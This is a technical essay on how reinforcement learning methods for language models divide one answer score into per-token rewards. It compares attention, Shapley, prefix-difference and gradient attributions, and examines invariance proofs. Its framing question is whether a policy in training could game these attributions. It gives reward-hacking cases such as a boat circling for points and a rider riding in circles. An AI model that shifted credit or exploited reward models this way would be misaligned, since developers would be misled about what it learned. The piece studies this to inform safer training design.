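# Can Policies Learn to Game Token-Level Reward Attributions?

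## From one score per answer to one reward per token

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. After a first stage of training on large amounts of text, developers usually train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a second model or a program scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Usually each answer gets a single score. Some newer methods divide that score among the tokens, so that most of the training signal falls on the tokens responsible for the score. To divide it, they use feature attribution, a technique from research on explaining neural networks. An explanation normally has no effect on the model it explains, but in these methods it becomes part of the reward, so a model that could influence the explanation might be rewarded for doing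 so.

### How a score becomes an update

The policy is the language model being trained, which assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. Transitions are deterministic because the next state is the current text with that token added. The reward is typically zero at every step but the last, and nearly all training systems leave out discounting, so a reward counts in full however many tokens later it arrives.

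That last reward often comes from a reward model. In the standard recipe, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second network learns to give each answer a number r such that the difference between the numbers predicts the choice:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

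The number r is the sequence-level score. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change its predictions. A score of 3 therefore means little by itself, and so does one fifth of that score assigned to a single token. In mathematics and programming, a program that checks the final answer can replace the reward model, but the signal still comes at the end.

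The developer then freezes the reward model and trains the policy to maximize

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model).

The reference model is a copy of the policy from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved away from the copy's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is used because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy that moves far enough from the copy tends to find answers that score well but read badly. Implementations estimate the penalty for each token from the probabilities the two models give it. Ordinary training therefore already includes a kind of token-level reward, but as Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it carries no information about how to raise the score.

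Two algorithms do most of the work of turning rewards into updates: PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Both compute an advantage A for each token, which expresses how much better things went than a baseline. A positive advantage makes the sampled token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability at the time of sampling, both algorithms maximize

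min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. The effect is that the push on a token stops once its probability has moved in the desired direction by more than the fraction ε.

The algorithms compute the advantage A differently. PPO trains another network, the value function, to predict the reward-to-go at each token. The reward-to-go is the sum of rewards from that token to the end of the answer. In the simplest version, A is the actual reward-to-go minus the prediction. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has no value function. To compute A, it samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. When intermediate steps are also rewarded, *DeepSeekMath* sets each token's A to the sum of the normalized rewards from that token onward.

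### A ten-token answer

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the policy writes "Sure! The capital of Australia is Canberra, mate". GRPO samples four answers. Two name Canberra and score 3; the other two name Sydney, are otherwise identical, and score 1. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so every token in the correct answers gets an advantage of +1, including "Sure", "of" and "mate". Every token in the wrong answers gets −1, including the seven harmless ones before "Sydney", if each word and punctuation mark counts as one token. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves more generally that, with a single final reward and no discounting, the advantage in GRPO does not depend on a token's position in the answer.

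Giving every token in an answer the same signal does little harm in the example. The first seven tokens are the same in all four answers, so the pushes on them cancel, leaving mostly the push on the choice of city. The closing ", mate" also becomes more likely after "Canberra" and less likely after "Sydney", for no good reason. Over enough answers, a uniform signal points roughly the right way, but it takes many answers when they differ in hundreds of places at once. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, puts reasoning answers at about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Zhang calls the shared advantage a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter answers.

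PPO should do better in principle. A perfect value function would predict a score of 2 through the word "is", since half the continuations go wrong, and 3 once "Canberra" appears. The jump would identify the token that mattered. As Zhang notes, researchers debate whether real value functions come anywhere near this.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions produced an outcome. One approach is to use a process reward model (PRM), which scores each reasoning step but requires labels for those steps. Attribution is attractive because it could provide a finer signal from a model the developer already has.

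### Three ways to divide the score

Feature attribution estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. For a reward model, the input is the prompt and answer, and the output is the score. In the simplest scheme, a token's reward is c × R, where c is the token's share of the credit and R is the score. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) sorts most attribution methods into three families.

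Reading attention weights adds almost no computation, less than any other way of dividing the score among tokens. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, builds its representation of each position as a weighted average over positions in the text. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so they can serve as each token's share of the score. But because they are never negative, they cannot mark a token as harmful, as *SCAR* (2025) points out. Researchers have also long disagreed about whether attention explains a model's predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out. According to a later review, *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), attention often failed to correlate with the gradient measures, though Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this did not make it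 useless as an explanation. Most of that evidence comes from small text classifiers with a single attention mechanism, so it may not carry over to large reward models.

The network represents each token as a list of numbers. Gradient methods calculate the rate at which the score would change if those numbers changed slightly. Some versions multiply the gradient by the numbers themselves. Integrated gradients, a common refinement, adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

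The third family of methods measures a token's contribution by removing the token, such as "Canberra", and recording how much the answer's score drops. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert and Lundberg, 2020) shows that many methods follow this pattern and differ in three choices: how to remove a part, which behavior of the model to watch, and how to summarize each part's influence. The drops from removing one token at a time may not add up to the score. Shapley values, which come from game theory and which *SCAR* applies to segments of an answer, do divide a total exactly. A segment's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the segments could be added to the text.

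These families can give very different results. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues measured how faithfully nine existing methods and their own identify the tokens that drive a model's output, on a logarithmic scale where zero means no better than random. When six language models continued short biographies, last-layer attention averaged 0.26, integrated gradients 1.78 and occlusion, a removal method, 3.67. On short factual prompts, the figures were −0.04, 0.48 and 0.46. The models were predicting words, not scoring answers, so we can't tell from these results which family divides a reward best. But the same answer with the same score would probably earn different token rewards under different methods.

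Here is one possible division of the Canberra answer, with invented shares:

| Token | GRPO advantage from the single score | Credit share | Token reward | Reward-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | +1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 3.00 |
| ! | +1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 2.94 |
| The | +1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 2.88 |
| capital | +1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 2.82 |
| of | +1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 2.52 |
| Australia | +1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 2.46 |
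| is | +1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 2.16 |
| Canberra | +1 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 2.10 |
| , | +1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| mate | +1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

"Canberra" now receives more than half the score. In the last column, the reward-to-go is still the full 3.00 at "Sure" and drops sharply only after "Canberra". An algorithm that uses reward-to-go therefore reduces credit mainly for the tokens after the decisive one, and still depends on its baseline to adjust the credit for those before it.

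### Two ways to gain reward without a better answer

Reward hacking means earning a high measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Yang and colleagues retell the classic case of a program trained on a boat-racing game, with rewards for collecting items as well as for winning. The program abandoned the race and circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern as a gap between a proxy reward and the true objective, where training makes outputs more likely if they raise the proxy reward but lower the true objective. In language models, the familiar symptoms are padding and flattery.

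With token rewards there are two quantities to push on. For small changes,

change in token reward ≈ c × (change in R) + R × (change in c).

A policy can exploit the first term by finding text that the reward model overrates. This is ordinary reward hacking, and it doesn't require attribution. In attribution gaming, the policy exploits the second term by changing how the score is divided among tokens. Suppose that ending on a particular phrase raises the share of "Canberra" from 0.60 to 0.80 while the score stays at 3 and the answer is no better. Any benefit to the policy then comes only from the changed division. In practice the two will often occur together, since a phrase that a reward model overrates may well attract credit too.

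The phrase may not bring any benefit. If the shares always add up to one, the token rewards still total 3 after the move. Gaming can help the policy only if the shares can add up to something else, or if the training algorithm responds to where in the answer the reward is placed. The question is then whether a policy in training can raise its reward, or steer its own updates, just by changing how the score is divided among tokens, and whether this adds anything to the hacking that already happens with whole-answer scores.

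Yang and colleagues argue that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer degrees of freedom, and that each component a designer adds to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit. Chan and colleagues, who split the score among tokens according to attention weights, offer a proof that the split leaves the best policy unchanged, and conclude that it has no downside for finding a policy that maximizes reward. If the proof holds under real training conditions, any extra opportunities for exploitation that the split creates are harmless.

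### Two kinds of access

How a policy could game the attribution depends largely on which network computes it. Some methods use a separate, frozen reward model. Chan and colleagues read the attention weights of such a model, while *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) replaces tokens with a blank and measures how the model's score changes. Two policies that write the same answer to the same prompt then receive the same token rewards, even if their internal computations differ, so a policy can change how the reward is divided only by writing different text.

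In the other arrangement, the policy's own weights produce the attribution. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) and *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) use attention patterns from the model being trained to enlarge the updates on selected tokens. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026) masks parts of the reasoning and measures how far the policy's own probability for the answer drops. These methods rescale advantages rather than split a score, but the scaling factors act as credit shares. The same answer can be credited differently before and after an update, because the update changes the weights that compute the attribution. The policy can therefore change its attributions through those weights as well as through the text it writes.

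*Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) and the survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) make the same distinction for attacks on explanations, separating those that alter the input from those that alter the model. According to the survey, both kinds aim to change the explanation without changing the model's predictions. Attribution gaming similarly changes the token-level rewards without changing the sequence-level score. But an attacker chooses a target explanation and searches for a change that produces it, while a policy in training has no such target. It can only repeat what happened to receive more reward among the answers it sampled, so training may never find a manipulation that an attacker could construct.

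## How an attribution method turns a score into token rewards

Each method in this section takes a prompt, a finished answer of T tokens and the answer's score R, and assigns a number to each token. The methods differ in what they measure, whether a token's number can be negative, and whether the numbers add up to R. A three-word answer with invented numbers shows most of these differences. Suppose someone asks how a film was and the policy writes "slow but moving", where each word is one token. A reward model trained to prefer favorable reviews gives this answer a score of 3.

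### Attention shares

Attention Based Credit (ABC), the method of Chan and colleagues, uses numbers that the reward model computes anyway. The model calculates its score from its representation of the last position in the text. In the final layer, several attention heads work in parallel, each with its own weights. ABC takes the weights that run from the last position to every other one, averages them over the heads, drops those on the prompt and rescales the rest to sum to one. The result is the credit share c_t of token t, and the token reward is

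r_t = β c_t R + (1 − β) R · [t = T],

where [t = T] equals 1 at the last token and 0 elsewhere. This β is a mixing weight and has nothing to do with the β of the KL penalty. At β = 0 the whole score arrives at the end, as in ordinary training, and at β = 1 all of it follows the attention weights. Chan and colleagues first write the method as a bonus on top of the final score, which would double the total. The mixture keeps the total at R for any β. PPO then receives these rewards together with the usual KL penalty for each token.

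The method adds almost no computation. Its main practical restriction is that the policy and the reward model must use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Otherwise, the shares would correspond to different tokens from the ones the policy chose.

Suppose the attention shares for "slow", "but" and "moving" are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60. With β = 1, the words receive rewards of 0.90, 0.30 and 1.80, so "slow" gets a positive reward even though it makes the review less favorable. No set of attention shares could make that reward negative, because r_t always has the same sign as R. If the answer had scored −3, "moving" would have received −1.80.

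Chan and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that it partly corrects itself, because an answer with both good and bad parts tends to score near zero, so the misplaced rewards are small. But the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, which weakens this argument. If a developer subtracted 5 from every score, "slow but moving" would score −2 and all three words would lose reward. PPO's baseline can offset the average effect of such a shift but not the part that varies with the shares, so how the score is divided matters more when the score is far from zero.

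### Shapley values

*SCAR* cuts the answer into N units and treats them as players in a cooperative game. The value v(S) of a set of units S is the reward model's score for the answer with the units in S in place and blanks everywhere else, and v of the empty set is zero by definition. For "slow but moving", the scores might be:

| Words left in place | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| slow | −2 |
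| but | 0 |
| moving | 4 |
| slow, but | −1 |
| slow, moving | 2 |
| but, moving | 4 |
| slow, but, moving | 3 |

There are six orders in which the three words could arrive. In two of them "slow" comes first and moves the score from 0 to −2. When it follows only "but", it moves the score from 0 to −1, and when it follows only "moving", from 4 to 2. In the last two orders it arrives after both and moves the score from 4 to 3. The six changes are −2, −2, −1, −2, −1 and −1, so the Shapley value of "slow" is their average, −1.5. The same calculation gives "but" 0.5 and "moving" 4, and the three values add up to 3. In general,

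SV_i = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The policy receives SV_i at the last token of unit i and nothing at the unit's other tokens. A mixing weight (here α) can leave part of the score at the end of the answer, as in ABC.

*SCAR* shows how its rewards differ from attention-based ones using a sentence about scenes that were "disturbing to sit through" but contributed to a powerful and moving story. Each word of the quoted phrase receives a negative reward, and "moving" receives +4.0 out of a total of about 10. Attention assigns almost no reward to the early words and a significant share to the final period.

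Shapley values can be negative, but they still depend on the arbitrary zero. If the developer adds 5 to every score but leaves v of the empty set at zero, each of the three words gains 5/3, because the extra 5 goes to whichever word arrives first. The value of "slow" would then be about +0.17. The signs show whether a word raised or lowered the score only if a blank answer really scores close to zero.

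Exact Shapley values require a score for every subset of the N units, 2^N in all. With 20 units, that is more than a million calls to the reward model for one answer. *SCAR* reduces this number in two ways. It uses single tokens as units for very short answers, grammatical phrases for medium-length ones, and whole sentences for long ones. It also replaces Shapley values with Owen values, which arrange the units in nested groups. To credit a word inside a phrase, the calculation varies which of that phrase's words are included but keeps every other phrase entirely in or entirely out. The number of calls then grows with N² instead of 2^N.

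The computation still takes noticeable time. In a summarization comparison with one run per method, the single-token version earned less reward per GPU hour than ABC, while the phrase version reached higher reward than the other methods in the same time. Coarser units are less precise, though, because every token in a phrase gets the same attribution.

### Differences between prefixes

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, obtain signed rewards much more cheaply. A reward model that reads from left to right builds a representation at every position in a single pass, although it normally uses only the last one for scoring. RED applies the scoring layer to all of them and rewards each token with the change in the running score:

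r_t = R(prompt and first t tokens) − R(prompt and first t − 1 tokens).

These rewards sum to the score of the full answer minus the score of the prompt alone, because the intermediate scores cancel. The prompt's score is the same for every answer to that prompt, so it does not affect which answer does better. Adding a constant to every score does not change r_t. Li and colleagues also allow the rewards to be mixed with the final score. They use the rewards with PPO and with RLOO, a simpler algorithm whose baseline is the average score of the other sampled answers.

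If the reward model treats an unfinished answer like one with blanks at the end, the running score of "slow but moving" goes from 0 to −2, −1 and 3. The token rewards are the changes in that score: −2, +1 and +4. These are the contributions from only one of the six Shapley orders, the order in which the policy wrote the words.

Under RED, nothing the policy writes after "slow" can change that word's reward of −2, because RED does not attribute the final score to parts of the finished text. With attention, Shapley values or gradients, by contrast, later words can change the credit of earlier ones. The Shapley value of "slow" depends on how it combines with "moving", and any additional word would take a share of the attention.

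The running score depends on how accurately the reward model scores unfinished text. Zhang (2025), a co-author of *SCAR*, objects in the research proposal *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* that reward models are trained on complete answers, so their scores for partial ones are often inaccurate. The proposal presents Shapley values as a remedy, but those values also come from scoring incomplete text, and a sentence with gaps in the middle may be even less like the reward model's training data than one that stops early. Zhang acknowledges part of this problem, saying that v(S) would ideally be the average score after the policy had filled the gaps and that leaving them blank is a practical substitute.

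### Linear fits and the softmax

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, also score incomplete copies of an answer, but they use two general-purpose explanation tools, SHAP and LIME. Both tools mask different sets of tokens, collect the reward model's scores for the masked copies and fit a linear approximation:

score ≈ φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_T z_T,

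where z_t is 1 if token t is present and 0 if the mask hides it. The coefficient φ_t is the token's estimated contribution. The tools differ in how heavily each masked copy counts in the fit. SHAP chooses the weights so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values, while LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original.

Koo and colleagues do not use the coefficients directly as rewards. They first pass them through a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one:

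s_t = exp(φ_t) / (exp(φ₁) + … + exp(φ_T)), r_t = w₁ s_t R + w₂ R, with w₁ + w₂ = 1.

If the second part, w₂R, is added only once, at the last token, the total is R. The formula as printed also allows adding it at every token, which would make the total grow with the length of the answer.

The softmax keeps the order of the tokens but discards their signs. For the film review, the methods so far give these token rewards, with the whole score divided in each case:

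| Word | Attention | Shapley value | Prefix difference | Softmax of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | +0.90 | −1.50 | −2.00 | +0.01 |
| but | +0.30 | +0.50 | +1.00 | +0.09 |
| moving | +1.80 | +4.00 | +4.00 | +2.90 |
| Total | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

In the last column, "slow" goes from a clear penalty to a tiny bonus. The softmax also makes each token's share depend on the scale of the score. Halving all three Shapley values would keep their proportions the same but reduce the share of "moving" from 97 to 81 percent. In a long answer where no single token matters much, the shares are nearly equal. For example, with 500 tokens and coefficients between −0.1 and 0.1, every share is close to 1/500.

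Koo and colleagues search for the weights w₁ and w₂, and can also add terms to the formula so that SHAP, LIME and attention each have a weight. They run 25 short trials, each of which trains the policy with PPO on 80 samples and then measures its average score on held-out prompts. The first five trials spread the weights over the possible range. Bayesian optimization then fits a statistical model to the results and proposes the next weights to try. Koo and colleagues use the best weights found for a full training run. Because the held-out scores come from the same reward model, the search selects weights that lead to high scores from that model, without checking that they divide the score faithfully among tokens. The search therefore selects to some extent for attributions that happen to raise the score, before the policy has had a chance to exploit them.

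### Gradients of the score

Masking requires many scores per answer. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* avoids this in a method called P2T, short for process-to-token. The quantity of interest is the drop in the score when a padding token, which models use to fill empty space, replaces token i. Measuring it exactly takes one pass through the reward model for each token. P2T instead estimates all T drops from one forward and one backward pass:

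I_i ≈ ∇R(e_i) · (e_i − e_pad).

Here e_i and e_pad are the lists of numbers that represent the token and the padding token, and ∇R(e_i) is the gradient of the score at e_i. The formula treats this gradient as constant all the way from the token to the padding token. Replacing a token with padding is a large change, so the estimate can be far off if the gradient changes along the way.

The choice of replacement also matters. P2T tested four in an ablation, and the trained model's average accuracy ranged from 50.3 percent with an end-of-text token to 53.8 percent with padding. If the attributions simply identified the responsible tokens, an arbitrary choice of replacement should affect accuracy less than this.

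A softmax again turns the estimates into shares, and the token reward is

r_i = R + ω R · softmax(I)_i, with ω = 0.6 by default.

By the formula, these rewards add up to (T + ω)R, although the paper states that they add up exactly to the original score. The sum is larger because every token receives the whole of R before the attribution adds anything. In the film example, removing "slow" from the full answer raises the score by 1, while removing "but" or "moving" lowers it by 1 or 4, respectively. If the gradients estimated these changes perfectly, the three words would receive rewards of 3.01, 3.08 and 4.70, a total of 10.8 for an answer that scored 3.

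P2T does not turn these numbers into rewards-to-go. It adds them to the GRPO advantage of the same token:

new A_i = A + α r_i,

with α = 0.1 for models that reason briefly and 1.0 for models that reason at length. In this sum A comes from whether the final answer is correct, while R comes from a PRM that rates the reasoning. Suppose that two of eight sampled answers are correct, so that each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58, and that the PRM nevertheless gives one of the wrong answers 0.8. With α = 1, every token of that answer ends up at +0.22 or higher, and training makes the wrong answer more likely. The cause is the undivided R, and a policy could exploit it by ordinary reward hacking of the PRM. The attributed part is only 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, spread over the whole answer, so a policy would have much less to gain from shifting the shares.

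Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, apply the same idea to tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. The score comes from a judge, a language model that reads the question, the answer and one criterion from a checklist, and outputs "True" or "False". The judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. For each criterion that the answer meets, the method computes

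b_t = ∇ log p(verdict) · e_t, c_t = softmax(b / τ)_t.

The first expression estimates how much token t contributed to the judge's confidence in its verdict, compared with an input of all zeros. The temperature τ controls how unequal the shares are. Zhang and colleagues justify the method by showing that the b_t add up, approximately, to the total change in the log-probability. The softmax does not preserve this property, because it makes the shares add up to one whatever the b_t add up to.

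With several criteria, each carrying a weight w_k, the token reward is

r_t = Σ over the criteria met of w_k c_{k,t} / Σ of the positive w_k.

The rewards add up to the answer's ordinary checklist score, and computing them takes one backward pass for each "True" verdict. The formula allows a checklist to give faults negative weights, which restore a form of negative credit. Suppose that naming Canberra is worth 5 points and irrelevant chatter is worth −2. If "mate" has a share of 0.05 for the first criterion and 0.80 for the second, its reward is (5 × 0.05 − 2 × 0.80) / 5 = −0.27. However, a criterion that the answer fails to meet contributes nothing, so no token is penalized for an omission.

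The last step of Grad2Reward makes the update depend on which tokens get the credit. Zhang and colleagues compute the reward-to-go at every token, subtract the mean over all tokens of all answers in the group, and divide by the standard deviation. If the four Canberra and Sydney answers, with scores of 3 and 1, all have the credit shares from the earlier table, the mean reward-to-go over the 40 tokens is 1.42 and the standard deviation is 1.03. In a correct answer, "Canberra" has an advantage of +0.66, the comma after it −1.09 and "mate" −1.24, while ordinary GRPO would give all three +1. The update makes the closing words of the best answers less likely simply because little reward remains after them. Moving credit from an early token to a later one, without changing the score, raises the reward-to-go of every token in between.

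### Credit for the update instead of the token

A token can be responsible for most of the score even when changing its probability would gain little. If the policy already writes "Canberra" 99 times out of 100, raising that word's probability further achieves almost nothing. DATC, the method in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), therefore measures how much GRPO's upcoming update at each position would raise the reward model's score.

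The method first computes the gradient of the score with respect to each token's representation. It multiplies the gradient at position t by the representation of each word b in the vocabulary, which gives v_t(b), a linear estimate of how choosing b at that position would affect the score. It then subtracts the average of v_t under the policy's probabilities p_t to get C_t(b), the estimated benefit of b over the policy's typical choice.

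The second step compares two directions in the space of the policy's logits, the raw numbers behind its probabilities. One is the direction g_t in which the estimated score rises fastest, and the other is the direction k_t that makes the sampled token a_t more likely. Their inner product is

d_t = g_t · k_t = [ p_t(a_t) C_t(a_t) − Σ over b of p_t(b)² C_t(b) ] / σ,

where σ is the scale that GRPO uses to normalize scores. When the sampled token becomes more likely, other candidates become less likely, and the sum over b accounts for this. A positive d_t means that making the token more likely should raise the score.

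Suppose that only "Canberra" and "Sydney" are possible, with estimated effects of +1 and −1 and σ = 1. d_t for "Canberra" is 0.5 when the policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and falls to 0.036 when the policy gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9.

In the third step, DATC multiplies the advantage A of the whole answer by a weight for each token:

w_t = T · softmax(A d / τ)_t, new A_t = A w_t.

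If A is positive, tokens with a high d_t receive a larger share of the encouragement. If A is negative, tokens with a low d_t receive a larger share of the discouragement. Hu and colleagues reproduce one training answer in which the policy named a search engine from clues that did not identify one. The answer had a negative advantage, and the word "Google" received an especially large weight.

The weights are positive and average one, so A keeps its sign at every token and its mean over the answer. Training therefore still makes a harmful word in a good answer more likely, but by less. In the main experiments, the method standardizes the values within each answer and limits the weights to between one quarter and four. The reward model needs one backward pass per answer, which added 5.7 to 9.1 percent to total GPU time. Its tokenizer must also match the policy's.

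DATC also makes the two kinds of access harder to separate. The gradients come from a frozen reward model, but p_t comes from the policy that sampled the answer. Two policies could therefore generate the same answer and receive the same score but get different token weights, because they assigned different probabilities to alternative tokens that neither sampled.

### The methods side by side

In the table, a sign survives if a token's reward can have the opposite sign from the whole score. The entries on totals exclude the KL penalty.

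| Method | Model read | Do signs survive? | Do token rewards add up to the score? | How the result enters the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, Chan and colleagues | Frozen reward model: attention | No | Yes | As rewards in PPO |
| Koo and colleagues | Frozen reward model: scores of masked copies | No, the softmax removes them | Yes, if the undivided part arrives once | As rewards in PPO |
| *SCAR* | Frozen reward model: scores of text with blanks | Yes | Yes | As rewards in PPO, at the end of each unit |
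| RED, Li and colleagues | Frozen reward model: scores of prefixes | Yes | Yes, minus the score of the prompt alone | As rewards in PPO or RLOO |
| P2T, *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* | Frozen PRM: gradients | No, the softmax removes them | No, the total is (T + ω)R | Added to each token's GRPO advantage |
| Grad2Reward, Zhang and colleagues | Frozen copy of the initial policy, as judge: gradients | Only through criteria with negative weights | Yes | As reward-to-go, normalized over all tokens in the group |
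| DATC, Hu and colleagues | Frozen reward model: gradients; current policy: probabilities | No, they only change the size of the push | Does not divide the score; weights average one | Multiplies each token's GRPO advantage |

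## Whether dividing the score changes what the policy is trained to do

Chan and colleagues, *SCAR*, and Koo and colleagues all state that their token rewards leave the best policy unchanged, citing the same theorem about adding rewards to a reinforcement learning problem. If the theorem applied, a policy could shift credit between tokens without changing which answers training favors. But these methods do not meet all of the theorem's conditions. A weaker statement about the total reward of a complete answer still holds, but PPO does not train each token on that total.

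### Potential-based shaping

When success is rare, designers often add shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for intermediate progress. These can teach the wrong behavior. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) cites the example of a simulated bicycle rider that earned a reward for moving toward a goal. It learned to ride in small circles, collecting the reward on each approach without ever reaching the goal.

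Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping reward that avoids this problem:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s is the state before an action, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor, which equals 1 when rewards are not discounted. The potential Φ can be any function of the state. For the bicycle, it could be minus the distance to the goal. Riding closer would then earn a reward, riding the same distance away would bring an equal penalty, and the rewards and penalties over a full circle would add up to zero.

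Without discounting, the shaping rewards from state s to the end add up to Φ(final state) − Φ(s), because the potentials in between cancel. If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(s) remains. The policy is already in s when it chooses its next action, so this term changes the return of every available action by the same amount, and the best action stays the same. Suppose Φ is −1 after the words "slow but", and the policy can finish the review with "moving" for a score of 3 or with "dull" for a score of −4. The remaining rewards become 4 and −3, which are still 7 apart.

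Ng and colleagues also proved that any other shaping reward changes the best policy in some environment. A designer who uses one must therefore know more about the environment to be sure that the best policy stays the same.

The final potential must be zero. Otherwise, as Forbes and colleagues explain, citing a 2017 point by Grzes, an agent whose episodes can end in different states may steer toward the ending with the highest potential. This requirement matters greatly in text generation because the state contains everything written so far. Any token reward that depends only on the text so far is therefore a difference of potentials, with Φ equal to the running total of rewards. For example, if each exclamation mark earns a bonus of 1, the potential is the number of exclamation marks so far. A policy trained on that bonus would still fill its answers with exclamation marks, because the potential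 at the end is not zero.

### The three invariance proofs

Proposition 3.1 of Chan and colleagues concerns the version of ABC that adds attention-based rewards on top of the final score. If the finished answer has score R and credit shares c₁, …, c_T, the proof sets

Φ(s_t) = R (c₁ + … + c_t).

Subtracting neighboring potentials gives c_t R, the bonus for token t. The final potential is R, so this version doubles the total. Doubling every score does not change which answer scores best, but the KL penalty does not double, so the effect is the same as halving the strength of that penalty. The mixture that Chan and colleagues normally use avoids this side effect. They argue that the proposition still holds for any mixing weight β below 1, because some of the original reward remains. For β = 1, they point to good experimental results.

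*SCAR* cites the same theorem for its Theorem 3.1, but the proof in its Appendix A adds up the differences between the new and old rewards instead of constructing a potential. The Shapley values contribute α × R in total, and the method removes α × R from the last token, so the differences sum to zero over every complete answer. Every policy therefore has the same expected total under both rewards, and the same policy maximizes it. This argument is sound and also covers ABC's mixture, including β = 1.

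In Appendix B, Koo and colleagues define the potential as a weighted running sum of the attributions φ_i. They conclude that every additive attribution method, meaning one that approximates the score as a sum of token contributions, preserves the best policy. For SHAP and LIME, the sum equals the score only approximately. The proof also uses the raw attributions, whereas the training reward uses their softmax. The softmax rewards add up to the score more reliably, provided that the policy receives the undivided part of the score only once.

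Zhang restates *SCAR*'s theorem in the later research proposal, and *S2T-RLHF* (2026) also makes the claim. It learns token shares, normalizes them within each sentence and concludes that the resulting rewards are valid for policy-gradient training, with returns and advantages computed "in the usual way".

### Potentials that depend on the finished answer

The potentials of Chan and colleagues and of Koo and colleagues depend on more than the state, because they use the score and credit shares of the finished answer. After "slow but", the state is only the prompt and those two words. Suppose the policy then writes "moving", the answer scores 3, and the first two words hold 40 percent of the credit. The potential after "slow but" is 1.2. If the policy writes "dull" instead, and the answer scores −4 with 30 percent of the credit on the first two words, the potential at the same point is −1.2.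 In the proof of the theorem, −Φ(s) cancels because it is the same for every next word. Here it differs between "moving" and "dull", so it affects which word the policy is trained to choose.

Chan and colleagues partly address this by defining the finished answer as whatever the policy would write from the current text onward. If the policy always chooses its most probable token, the current text determines the rest of the answer, so the potential is a function of the state. But they also subtract Φ(s) from Φ(s′) in their proof as if both contained the same score and the same shares, which holds only if the new token is the one the policy would have chosen. When training samples a different token, the two states lead to different finished answers, and the difference between their potentials is no longer the reward that ABC gives. These are the cases that matter, because the policy learns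 by comparing such alternatives.

Later extensions of the theorem do not remove the problem. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that a potential may depend on all the states visited so far, but this adds nothing for text, where the current state already includes the earlier ones. Forbes and colleagues allow potentials that depend on almost anything, including earlier training episodes, but require the shaping reward to be "future-agnostic", meaning independent of actions the agent has yet to take. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a still broader family of shaping rewards that are future-agnostic and, by the end of each episode, subtract everything they added during it. *SCAR* and ABC's mixture subtract what they add but are not future-agnostic.

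### What equal totals guarantee

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) provides a better foundation for these methods. It studies how to move a delayed reward to the actions that caused it, in decision problems where a reward may depend on the whole sequence of states and actions instead of only on the current step. Two problems are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected total reward in both. They are strictly return-equivalent if the expected total is also the same for every individual episode. Return-equivalent problems have the same best policies because the best policies are those with the highest expected total reward.

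ABC's mixture and *SCAR* are strictly return-equivalent to the single score at the end. So is the method of Koo and colleagues if it adds the undivided part once. This requires neither a potential nor faithful attributions, since the totals would match even if the credit shares were random. If an algorithm compared complete answers by their total token reward, a policy could not gain by shifting credit between tokens.

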